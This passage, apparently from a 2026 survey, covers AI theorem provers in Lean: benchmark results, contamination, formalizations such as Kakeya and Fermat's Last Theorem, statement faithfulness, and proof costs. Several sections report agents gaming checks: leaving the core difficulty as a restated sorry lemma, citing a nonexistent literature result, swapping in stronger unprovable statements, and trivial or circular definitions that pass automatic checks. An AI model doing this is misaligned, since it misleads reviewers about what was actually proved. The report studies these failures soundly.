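A model can also score low because it runs out of turns. A proof counts only if the model submits it, and many models use up their 40 turns without submitting one, despite a turn counter and increasingly urgent warnings. Vals AI found that DeepSeek V4, the most extreme case, proves nearly everything it submits but almost never submits. Its 16% score therefore reflects its difficulty with the turn limit more than its mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 54% on ProofBench in 40 turns, while the same model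 family proved 99.7% of PutnamBench in EUREKA, where a run can last 10,000 turns and restart. The problems and software also differ, so the turn limit explains only part of the gap.

A single hard theorem can decide a place at the top. One example, from Robin Hartshorne's standard algebraic geometry textbook, is that cutting a variety (a shape defined by polynomial equations) with a hypersurface that does not contain it leaves pieces exactly one dimension smaller. Aristotle proved this theorem after developing about 450 lines of supporting theory. Aleph failed under a limit of $75 per problem, failed again in three repeat runs, and succeeded when Vals AI raised the limit to $500, with the proof costing $113. Vals AI's notes describe the theorem as one that no language model had proved, but three Claude models now have full scores, so they must have proved it too.

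Aristotle and Aleph can also return a whole file with separate lemmas, while the other models have to fit everything into one proof. Vals AI could not switch off Aristotle's web search, and Aristotle used it on 60 of the 100 problems. It solved 46 of those 60 and all 40 of the others, probably because it searched most on the problems it found hardest.

### Have the models seen the answers?

On the original PutnamBench page, Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that direct contamination was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of its problems. They also planned to leave proofs out of the benchmark to limit leaks into training data. Published proofs have since removed that protection. Axiom Math, for example, has released Lean proofs of all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and later models could have been trained on them. Informal solutions to older problems were already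 online. A model that can reproduce one still has to write the proof in Lean, but it doesn't have to find the idea.

The safest test uses problems that did not exist when the model was trained. Chung and colleagues tested Goedel-Architect on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which took place after the training cutoff of every model in their system. They wrote the Lean statements with help from Claude Opus 4.7. Goedel-Architect solved three of the six problems, each time starting from an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

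Three out of six is well below the 88.8% that Goedel-Architect reached on PutnamBench with informal proofs, but olympiad problems at this level are harder than most Putnam problems. The 2025 IMO is a better comparison because its problems are similarly difficult and a year older. Goedel-Architect solved four of those six, again mostly with Gemini's help. A difference of one problem is no evidence of memorization, although six problems are too few to rule it out.

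In its standard run on PutnamBench, without informal proofs, Goedel-Architect solved 7 of the 12 problems from 2025 and about 76% of the benchmark's other problems. A system with a true success rate of 76% would solve seven or fewer out of twelve about one time in seven, so the lower rate on the 2025 problems could easily be chance.

EUREKA's first runs proved 85.7% of PutnamBench but only 5 of 24 problems from the 2025 Putnam and the 2025 and 2026 IMOs. Even if all five were Putnam problems, it would have proved only 5 of that exam's 12, far below its PutnamBench rate. Familiarity with older problems could explain the gap, but so could a weaker setup, since Ganguly and colleagues ran the recent problems earlier, before they began logging which version of the model they used. Restarts raised the total to 22 of 24, including all 12 Putnam problems. If training data helped EUREKA with the older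 problems, it seems to have affected how soon the system found a proof more than whether it found one.

The best evidence that provers can handle new problems comes from contests. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems before the competition ended, when no solutions had been published, and the other four over the next few days. Ganguly and colleagues list three systems that proved all six problems from the 2026 IMO: AxiomProver, EasyProver (which runs on Claude Fable 5) and HOA (which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol). EUREKA proved five. Memorized solutions probably explain little of these results, and the strongest provers would likely do well on a new Putnam paper too.

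### How much depends on Mathlib

These benchmarks also favour mathematics that Lean already supports. Putnam problems use integers, polynomials, matrices and integrals, which Mathlib defines and covers with thousands of theorems. ProofBench includes more graduate mathematics, but Ravi and colleagues selected only problems that they could state and prove with the current Mathlib. Some of these problems need a theorem only recently added to Mathlib, so they test whether a model can look it up.

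StochBench is a 2026 collection of 450 theorems about random processes, and several of its creators also worked on EUREKA. They stated 114 of the theorems using definitions from Mathlib or a small shared file. The other 336 involve objects that Mathlib does not define, so each statement assumes whatever properties of them it needs. EUREKA proved 97.4% of the first group and 72.3% of the second.

Ganguly and colleagues think missing definitions account for most of the gap. That is plausible, because a prover working from a list of assumed properties has no library of theorems about the object. But the second group may also contain harder mathematics, and some of its statements may be wrong. EUREKA spent an hour trying to disprove each theorem it had failed to prove, and it disproved two, both from the second group.

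## Success rates on long proofs and whole papers

Unlike a PutnamBench problem, a research paper usually introduces its own definitions, and its main theorem can depend on hundreds of lemmas. Some of those lemmas may come from other papers that nobody has formalized.

A false lemma in a short proof wastes a few attempts, but in a long project agents can build on a false lemma or a wrong definition for days before anyone notices. A larger plan is also more likely to contain a false statement, and some projects are very large. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, contains about 29,500 theorems.

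According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

### Single theorems from the research literature

The Lean developers' benchmark lean-eval collects hard theorems that need at most a page or so of setup beyond Mathlib's definitions. Most have a published proof, so the main task is to formalize it. The organizers write on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* that they hoped most of the problems would be too hard for public frontier models at launch.

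In June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led lean-eval with 45 solved problems. By November 23, Axiom Prover led with 264, including Mostow's rigidity theorem in geometry and Milnor's exotic sphere, a seven-dimensional space equivalent to an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

These counts are not success rates, because the organizers add new problems over time and the leaderboard shows only the solutions that participants submit, not their failures. The leaderboard also puts the commercial prover Aristotle at a disadvantage, because the organizers usually dropped any problem that Aristotle could solve in a single query.

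ArXivLean, a benchmark from the evaluation platform MathArena, uses theorems from recent preprints. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the benchmark's creators choose new results with concise statements. Someone experienced in Lean then compares each formal statement with its source and keeps only theorems whose proofs look feasible in Lean. Like ProofBench, the benchmark therefore probably favours fields that Mathlib covers well. In May 2026 the best system had reportedly proved 14 of 41 theorems, and the best general models 7. Those figures are probably out of date, given how far ProofBench scores rose between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4.

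### Open problems

An agent working on an open problem has to find the argument as well as formalize it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, on 353 Lean statements of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system solved nine of them. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences.

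Erdős problem 125 shows how such a proof is put together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Consider the share of the numbers up to N that equal a number from A plus a number from B. The problem, open since 1996, is whether this share stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

An early plan put the main claim into a single lemma. AlphaProof, a specialist prover that the agent could call, failed to prove it. The agent then split off two smaller lemmas, one that some powers of 3 and 4 are nearly equal and one that the sums have a gap near those powers.

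A little arithmetic shows the gap. Suppose 3^k and 4^m are both about N. The largest number in A below 3^k is (3^k − 1)/2, and the largest in B below 4^m is (4^m − 1)/3. Any sum below N is then at most about N/2 + N/3 = 5N/6, which leaves a gap between 5N/6 and N. The full proof repeats this thinning at more and more scales and shows that the answer to the problem is no.

The nine solutions came from the full agent, the most elaborate of four. The basic agent runs separate copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro in a repair loop with notes, much like AxProverBase. The full agent adds AlphaProof and a shared pool of partial proofs. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks them, and the ranking influences which ones the agents develop further.

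Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the basic agent on the nine problems that the full agent had solved, and it solved all of them. Because the test included only those nine, it could not show whether the basic agent would have solved problems that the full agent missed. In a closer comparison on six of the nine, the full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but about twice as expensive on the other four. Versions of the basic agent that ran on two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved none.

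Moalla and colleagues ran another simple harness, h1, on the same six problems. It succeeded in 69% of single attempts, compared with 72% for the full DeepMind agent. Lean timed out on all of h1's attempts at problem 125, so h1 must have been more reliable than the DeepMind agent on the other five.

When the full agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`. Explicit instructions not to do this made no difference. In other cases it left out the proof of a result that it described as known from the literature, but no such result existed.

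### Newer scores on open problems

General models have since overtaken AlphaProof Nexus on the OEIS conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models little more than a command line and a text editor. Giving them 476,000 mathematics papers to search made no difference, and neither did a more elaborate agent. Mathematicians have probably given many of these conjectures little attention. For 47% of them, the OEIS entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references.

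*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses harder problems. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, and four of the five models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none of them.

| Problems | System | Limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
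| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 3,000 sessions | 9 (2.5%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | – | 44 (9%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026 | $50 | 147 (30%) |
| Random 100 of the OEIS conjectures | Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | $200 | 44 (44%) |
| 68 harder Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | $300 | 2 (3%) |

The nine Erdős results in the first row also come from only seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out. Problems 12 and 138 are still open, because the system settled only two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

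GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five of the 68 conjectures with extra attempts, some of which had larger budgets. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. The average success rate therefore combines a few problems that the model solves reliably with many that it hardly ever solves, as with independent attempts on PutnamBench.

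One of the five was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1). Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like. This solution cost $405, so it does not count towards the benchmark score.

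These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then use up its budget proving a standard result that Mathlib lacks.

### Whole papers

Formalizing a paper means proving all its main results in one consistent Lean project. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that did this for two papers on Erdős problems. It started from each paper's LaTeX source and a list of target statements, and proved all seven targets. The three resulting developments range from 3,988 lines with 44 lemmas and theorems to 14,592 lines with 147. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

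Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and other people had already formalized parts of one of them. Larger collections are starting to appear, such as the dataset behind *Paper2Lean* (2026), which has Lean files for 20 papers in mathematical optimization.

### The three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture

The three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture says that a compact set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have a Hausdorff dimension of three, even if its volume is zero. Asher and colleagues' paper on Numina Fuse describes the formalization, which follows a recent proof by Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl. The released version has about 1,100 files and 650,000 lines of Lean.

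The team began working in Fuse in May 2026. People wrote and reviewed definitions and statements, while agents proved them, mostly with inexpensive models as lemma provers. Most of the definitions and main theorem statements date from this phase. Agents repeatedly strengthened statements that they could not prove, and proved lemmas again instead of reusing them. In response, the team made its reviewer agents stricter and added an agent that searches for existing results.

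The last phase, from August 26 to September 7, took place outside Fuse. One person directed Claude Opus 5 and the newly released Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, with several agents working in parallel and another reviewing their work. They added about 592,000 lines in 12 days, of which at most 288,000 were new. (Asher and colleagues say that roughly 35% of the lines were copies from other branches. That alone would leave about 385,000, so they presumably excluded other lines too.)

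For comparison, Fuse's agents wrote about 10,000 lines a day per session when one of the developers used them on lean-eval. Asher and colleagues conclude that swarms of unmonitored agents had become more effective than agents guided by users. The Kakeya project is weak evidence for this because its last phase used a newer model and started from definitions and statements that people had worked on for months. Long-winded proofs also inflate line counts.

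Even after the last phase, the main theorem depended on an unproved assumption. Its type in Lean was:

```lean
KakeyaDimensionThree : StickyFrostmanHypothesis → KakeyaSetConjecture 3
```

The arrow means "implies", so the theorem is that the conjecture holds if an estimate from the Guth–Wang–Zahl paper holds. An axiom check does not reveal this gap, because the estimate is an assumption in the theorem's statement, not an axiom. Someone has to read the statement to find it.

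A team from Nankai University and ByteDance had independently formalized a proof of the estimate. The released version combines the two projects and proves the conjecture without the assumption. Axiom Prover has also proved the three-dimensional conjecture as one of its lean-eval problems.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the autumn releases

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from August 2026, is about 20 times as long as the Kakeya project. Claude used about six billion output tokens to write it. People occasionally gave instructions about priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal.

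The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the theorem statements in a shared graph, much like Goedel-Architect's blueprint. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before other agents worked on it, and that this caught several false statements early. In one case, an agent had approved the lemma that if r times F equals r times G, then F equals G. This can fail when r times something nonzero is zero. On a clock face, for example, twice 1 o'clock and twice 7 o'clock are both 2 o'clock. Another agent gave a counterexample of this kind, and the first agent accepted that it had been wrong.

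The finished proof is hard to reuse. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

New research results now often come with a formal proof. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and had a Lean version the next day, as OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released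 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both have Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The largest batch is still OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 45% of which have Lean code. Xena reports that three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

None of these announcements includes a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that reports of AI solving open problems usually leave out the failures, often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost, and make it hard to tell how much people helped. Anthropic gives a token count for the Fermat run, but not the dollar cost or the number of earlier failed attempts. We can't calculate a success rate from the 722 papers without knowing how many problems OpenAI's models tried. The best available failure rates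 come from benchmarks that fix the problems in advance, and on the hardest of those, GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of 68 problems.

### Does the statement say what the author meant?

A Lean statement is faithful if it says what its author meant. One way for it to fail is to include an assumption that nothing satisfies:

```lean
theorem anything (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 < 0) : x = 37 :=
  absurd h (not_lt.mpr (sq_nonneg x))
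```

Lean accepts this theorem because no real number has a negative square, so there is no x that meets the assumption and makes the conclusion false.

The Kakeya project contained a less obvious version of the same mistake. A proposition in the paper concerns a family of thin tubes and a plank (a flat box). The Lean statement assumed that the convex hull of the tubes, the smallest convex shape containing them, equals the plank. This is impossible, so the agent could prove the proposition without doing any of the geometry.

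Fable 5.1 found this error in the last phase, after earlier review had missed it. The agents then corrected the statement, proved it, and confirmed that its assumptions can be satisfied.

In another error on the same project, an agent that could not prove a lemma replaced it with a stronger statement that was unprovable. A mathematician noticed the change in review. People later found three more errors: another assumption that nothing could satisfy, a Lean statement that was stronger than its blueprint entry, and a false statement about a quotient.

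Asher and colleagues therefore still want people to review definitions, main theorems and final releases, but nothing else. The record does not show whether Fable 5.1 could have replaced the human reviewers, because it arrived after they had found those errors.

Meta's Atlas library shows what errors can get through without human review. Thousands of autonomous agents worked through whole textbooks and produced more than 45,000 declarations. Within hours of the release, according to Asher and colleagues, experts found definitions that had been made trivial, theorems that assumed what they were supposed to prove, and a circular argument that the system's model judge had rated 5 out of 5.

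A Lean theorem can assume what it is meant to prove through a structure, which bundles an object with its properties. Suppose a textbook proves that every object of some kind has property P. If the Lean structure for these objects already includes P, the theorem follows immediately. The file passes the automatic checks because it contains no `sorry` and no extra axiom.

The Atlas errors are examples and do not show how common the problem is. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured the problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. For one agent, the share of statements that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share accepted as faithful. The acceptance test combined compilation with agreement between two language models, and matched the majority verdict of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases.

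How much a person has to read depends on the theorem's statement, which can be short even when the proof is very long. Anthropic's project proves the exact statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that was already in Mathlib. A wrong definition in the 13 million lines could have blocked the proof but could not have changed the meaning of the final theorem.

Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to judge because the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. This is reasonable, since a mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably make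 the classification false.

Projects can also test their formal statements before trying to prove them. For the OEIS conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that each Lean definition gives the correct first few terms of its sequence. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes a prompt for using an AI to check each statement against the original paper. The prompt suggests testing special cases of the definitions and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem.

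Sometimes a proof shows that the original question was unclear. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for Erdős problem 125 and part of problem 741 under one meaning of "density". People then specified which kind of density each question should use, and the agent solved the clarified versions too.

### What a mathematician can do now

The November 2026 guide by Liehr and colleagues is for mathematicians who want to check their own papers. It gives a basic set of prompts for a coding agent, meant to work for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on results proved in the paper itself or in Mathlib. Even a ten-page paper may not qualify, since it may cite a theorem that is missing from Mathlib and takes hundreds of pages to prove. The guide also has advice for longer papers. Liehr and colleagues now think that most of the special workflows and extra tools they needed in February and March are unnecessary.

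A small experiment at Anthropic suggests that people may also be able to formalize major theorems with ordinary subscriptions. Researchers used Prove2Me and three personal Claude Max plans to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days.

The guide is for verifying results, and the code need not be good enough for Mathlib. Authors still need to learn to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Liehr and colleagues practised by asking a language model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one with a subtle error, and trying to work out which was wrong.

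## What a proof costs

Published costs for PutnamBench range from $0.17 to about $300 per problem. The range is this wide partly because some systems are far more efficient than others, and partly because the averages cover different sets of problems, use different token prices and treat failed attempts differently.

### From tokens to dollars

A run costs the number of tokens of each kind times the price of that kind:

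cost = new input × price + cached input × price + output × price

Total token count is a poor guide to what a proof costs. EUREKA used 15.1 billion tokens on the problems it solved across eight benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues report that cached input made up 96.9% of those tokens but only 19.6% of the cost. Reasoning, which counts as output, made up 1.3% of the tokens and 51.3% of the cost.

EUREKA's costs are based on DeepSeek's off-peak rates of $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. Over a long run, the history the model rereads at each turn grew about tenfold, from 45,000 to 440,000 tokens, but the cost per turn only tripled. If cached input cost ten times as much, EUREKA's average cost on PutnamBench would rise from $0.17 to $0.45.

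A harness can also lose the discount on cached input by building a new prompt every round. AxProverBase works this way, and in one comparison by Moalla and colleagues it read at most 0.5% of its input from the cache, while h1 read between 74% and 94%. AxProverBase cost $17.39 per problem, with output making up 89% of the cost, compared with $9.00 and 34% for h1.

### Cost per attempt, per problem and per proof

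Dividing the same spending by the number of attempts, problems tried or theorems proved gives three different averages. The cost per solved theorem is the total spending, including what was spent on failed attempts, divided by the number of theorems proved.

Some reports average the cost of only the successful attempts, which can make a system look much cheaper. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition at $105.82 per problem when Moalla and colleagues counted four attempts at each. The best successful attempt out of six at each problem cost $29.01 on average.

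If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts until the first success is 1/p. The expected cost of a proof is then:

c / p

If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds one time in four, a proof costs $8 on average. On the hard Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom collected, GPT-6 Astra had a budget of up to $300 per problem and solved 2 of 68. If it spent the full $300 on every problem, each proof cost about $10,000.

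But $10,000 can't be expected to buy a proof of a given conjecture from that list. GPT-6 Astra reliably proves a couple of the conjectures, so those proofs cost far less, while no amount of spending may be enough to prove most of the others.

The formula fails here because it uses an average p for problems that differ widely. Take an invented benchmark where each attempt costs $1. Half the problems have p = 0.5, so a proof costs $2 on average, and half have p = 0.01, so a proof costs $100. The average p is 0.255, which suggests $3.92 per proof. The actual cost per solved theorem depends on when the prover gives up:

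| Attempts allowed per problem | Share solved | Cost per problem tried | Cost per solved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | $1.00 | $3.92 |
| 10 | 54.7% | $5.78 | $10.56 |
| 100 | 81.7% | $32.70 | $40.02 |

Every row uses the same model. A higher limit raises the average cost per proof because more of the money goes to hard problems. The cost per proof is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

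### Goedel-Architect's $294

Chung and colleagues report their spending in enough detail to check. One run of Goedel-Architect on all 672 PutnamBench problems cost $294, or $0.44 per problem. The average was $0.21 for each of the 508 solved problems and $1.14 for each of the 164 unsolved ones:

- Solved: 508 × $0.21 ≈ $107
- Unsolved: 164 × $1.14 ≈ $187

About 64% of the money went to problems the system never solved. Including that spending, the cost per solved theorem was $0.58, nearly three times the $0.21 per theorem spent on the solved problems alone.

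The later effort used informal proofs and up to four attempts per problem. It solved 597 problems for $985.67, or $1.65 each. If the $985.67 includes the original $294, each of the 89 additional theorems cost about $8.

EUREKA spent less on failures because it failed less often. Its eight benchmarks cost $307, of which 58% went to the runs that produced proofs, 15% to earlier attempts at problems it later proved, and 27% to problems it never proved.

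### Published costs on PutnamBench

| System | Date | Solved | Cost per problem | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUREKA | November 2026 | 99.7% | $0.17 | all runs, at off-peak list prices |
| NEAR AI | 2026 | 100% | $0.17 | DeepSeek's earlier prices; $0.49 at EUREKA's rates |
| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | 75.6% | $0.44 | all problems |
| h1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | October 2026 | 89.0% | $1.08 | all problems; cache use estimated |
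| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | 87.4% | about $4 | developer's figure |
| AxProverBase | February 2026 | 54.7% | $12.60 | average over several benchmarks, failures included |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 100% | $17.86 | all problems, with extra attempts at the last two |
| Humanfia | August 2026 | 100% | $44.50 | developer's figure |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 100% | $73.98 | all runs, except those on faulty statements |
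| Numina-Lean-Agent | January 2026 | 12 of 12 (Putnam 2025 only) | up to $150 | budget, not spending |
| Hilbert | 2025 | 55.9% | about $244 | estimate by Chung and colleagues |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 87.9% | $300 or more | estimate by Mistral AI |

Two other systems with full scores, Forall and Midas Prover, report $3.52 and $6.17 per problem.

Several of the higher figures are less reliable than they look. Requena and colleagues calculated AxProverBase's $12.60 as an average across PutnamBench, the FATE sets and LeanCat. Chung and colleagues give its total for PutnamBench as $8,467, but this does not appear to be a separate measurement, because it equals $12.60 times the benchmark's 672 problems, to the nearest dollar. The actual cost on PutnamBench may have been higher or lower.

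Numina-Lean-Agent runs on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 (Liu, 2026, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*). Moalla and colleagues put its budget for the 12 problems at $1,800, including $1,000 for the hardest, A5, which leaves an average of about $73 for each of the other eleven. In h1, GPT-5.2 alone proved all twelve for $565, including $81.52 for A5.

The Hilbert estimate implies a total of about $163,000 for the single run that solved 55.9%, not for the better-known 70% result. Chung and colleagues consider it too low because the published computing figures cover only successful proofs. It may also be too low because it presumably covers Gemini's share of the work but not the specialist lemma prover's. Requena and colleagues put Hilbert's use at 1.88 billion tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for AxProverBase. At $244 per problem, that would be 13 cents per million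 tokens, which is very cheap for a frontier model.

Mistral AI based its $300 estimate for Seed-Prover 1.5 on the allowance of ten days (240 hours) on an Nvidia H20 processor, which implies a rental price of $1.25 an hour. At 70 cents an hour, the same allowance would cost $168. Problems that Seed-Prover solved quickly must have cost less than the full allowance.

### Where the differences come from

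Aleph's average cost per proof is about 440 times EUREKA's, though both systems solved nearly every problem. No experiment measures exactly how much each cause contributes to that gap, but comparisons that hold the harness or the model fixed give a rough idea.

**The model's price.** In h1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.0% of PutnamBench at $1.08 per problem, while GPT-5.5 solved 87.5% at $5.28. At the prices Moalla and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 cost 36 times as much per new input token and 107 times as much per output token. Its cost per problem was only about five times as high, so it must have used far fewer tokens, and list prices therefore greatly exaggerate how much a cheaper model saves.

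The cost of a proof depends partly on the harness. Humanfia and h1 each solved 670 problems with GPT-5.5, but Humanfia averaged $44.60 and h1 averaged $9.17. Humanfia starts a fresh session every round and checks proofs only through shell commands. Goedel-Architect has a more elaborate design than h1 but costs about the same with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both reached 75.6%, Goedel-Architect at $0.44 and h1 at an estimated $0.46.

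Reasoning effort also affects cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 solved 89 of 100 Putnam problems at $20.63 each with low effort, and 99 at $5.34 each with high effort. Longer reasoning made each call more expensive but avoided many failed compilations.

Newer models can be much cheaper to use even at the same token price. Anthropic charged the same per token for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. In h1, Opus 4.5 spent $1,429 on the 2025 Putnam problems and proved seven of the twelve, while Opus 4.8 proved all of them for about $94. The two runs used different Lean versions of the problems, and Opus 4.8 may have seen solutions in training, so not all of this fifteenfold saving comes from better reasoning.

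The averages also depend on token prices. NEAR AI's average rises from $0.17 to $0.49 when Ganguly and colleagues reprice the same tokens at the rates they used for EUREKA. EUREKA's average would be about $0.34 if DeepSeek charged its peak-hour price, double the off-peak one, for every token.

How people pay for a model can matter as much as its list price. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) ran its system, Theo, on an ordinary $200 Claude subscription and proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench at about $5 each. That figure fairly reflects what the researchers paid, but it doesn't show what the same tokens would have cost at metered rates.

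The average cost of proving a Putnam problem depends heavily on whether the average includes the few very hard ones. Aleph's reports are the best evidence of this, because Logical Intelligence published one after each increase in the spending limit.

### How Aleph's average tripled

| Report | Limit per problem | New proofs | Average for the new proofs | Average for all proofs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
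| November 2025 | $100 | 500 | $23.39 | $23.39 |
| December 2025 | $300 | 137 | $168.20 | $54.23 |
| January 2026 | $1,000 | 31 | $349.46 | $67.93 |
| August 2026 | $500 more | 4 | about $1,084 | $73.98 |

The last four proofs added $4,336 to the total, or $1,084 each if the earlier costs did not change. That is about 46 times the cost per proof for the first 500.

The averages do not all cover the same things. Logical Intelligence (2025) calculated the November figure from the 500 successes alone. If each of the 160 failures used its full $100 allowance, the failures cost $16,000 and the successes $11,669, so the first run cost about $55 per solved theorem.

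From December on, Logical Intelligence included earlier failed attempts in a problem's cost once Aleph solved it. It still did not count attempts on problems that Aleph had not yet solved, or attempts made before a faulty statement was corrected. In the December batch, costs started from zero for 15 problems with corrected statements and for the 12 problems from the new Putnam competition. Logical Intelligence also switched to more expensive models for this run, so difficulty does not explain the whole increase from $23 to $168.

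Most of the January figure is money spent on earlier failed attempts. Of the 31 newly solved problems, 12 had corrected statements. According to Logical Intelligence, the cost of each of the other 19 includes $100 from the first run and $300 from the second, when Aleph failed to solve them. Those failed attempts account for about $7,600 of the batch's $10,833. The third run cost only about $104 per success.

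The August average is the most complete because there were no unsolved problems left to exclude. It still omits attempts on 28 faulty statements before they were corrected. Logical Intelligence reports a total cost of $49,714, with $1,469 spent on the most expensive problem. Someone who wanted any 500 proofs could have stopped after the first run and avoided most of that spending.

### The last two problems

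h1 shows the same pattern more starkly. With GPT-5.5, it first solved 670 problems at an average of $9.17, about $6,160 in all. Moalla and colleagues then made eight attempts at each of the remaining two. Seven succeeded on 2013 A5, which by then had a corrected statement, and one on 2021 A6. By their estimate, these attempts added $5,839. The last two problems thus cost nearly as much as the whole first campaign, and the average almost doubled to $17.86.

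That estimate assumes that the eight attempts ran in parallel and stopped as soon as one succeeded. All sixteen cost $7,939 in total, which would make the average $20.99.

Cheap systems also spend far more on some problems than on most. EUREKA's median solved problem on PutnamBench cost $0.08, but the most expensive 1% cost at least 18 times as much. A limit of $0.10 per problem would have been enough to solve 64% of the benchmark, and $0.18 would have been enough for 80%. *LEVER* (2026) ranks the problems by what NEAR AI's agent spent on its cheapest successful attempt at each. Of the 50 most expensive, 20 needed more than one attempt, and one took five and a half days. Outside the 150 most expensive, the median problem took about 20 minutes.

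A user can limit this spending by giving up on a problem early, but may abandon one that the model would have solved for a little more money.

### Open problems

AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 Erdős statements at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Tsoukalas and colleagues. The cost per solution is much higher once failed attempts are included. If the search had spent $300 on every statement, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes. That is close to the $10,000 implied by GPT-6 Astra's results on the harder Erdős conjectures, although both figures are calculated as if failures cost as much as successes.

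Later comparisons on single problems give much lower costs because they use problems that agents were already known to be able to solve. On five of the solved Erdős problems, the full DeepMind agent succeeded in 76% of attempts at an average cost of $317, and h1 succeeded in 82.5% at $121. Both averages follow DeepMind's convention of leaving out problems on which a trial produced no proof. Including that spending raises h1's average to $138, and the increase is small only because h1 usually succeeded on these five problems.

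### What the figures leave out

Failed runs are the most important omission from published costs, and they can cost far more than the published amount. On FormalQualBench's 23 qualifying-exam theorems, h1 with Opus 4.7 proved 9 at an average of $43.92, or about $395 in total, counting only the successful runs. Moalla and colleagues also made eleven failed attempts at Burnside's theorem, which cost a combined $6,000 and took 255 hours.

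*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a cost of $0.48 per proof for a set of theorems about programs. The true cost was somewhat higher, because 348 of the 2,198 sessions with the cheaper of its two models have no record of token use.

Most published costs cover only tokens, not the computers that run Lean. Including those computers would change the cost of an expensive prover very little. Aleph averaged about six hours per proof, so even a dedicated server at an assumed price of $1 an hour would add only $6 to its $74. For a cheap prover, the server can cost as much as the model. EUREKA's median solved problem took 59 minutes. Lean checking typically takes about 9% of a run, or roughly five minutes here, which would cost 9 cents at the same server price, compared with 8 cents for tokens.

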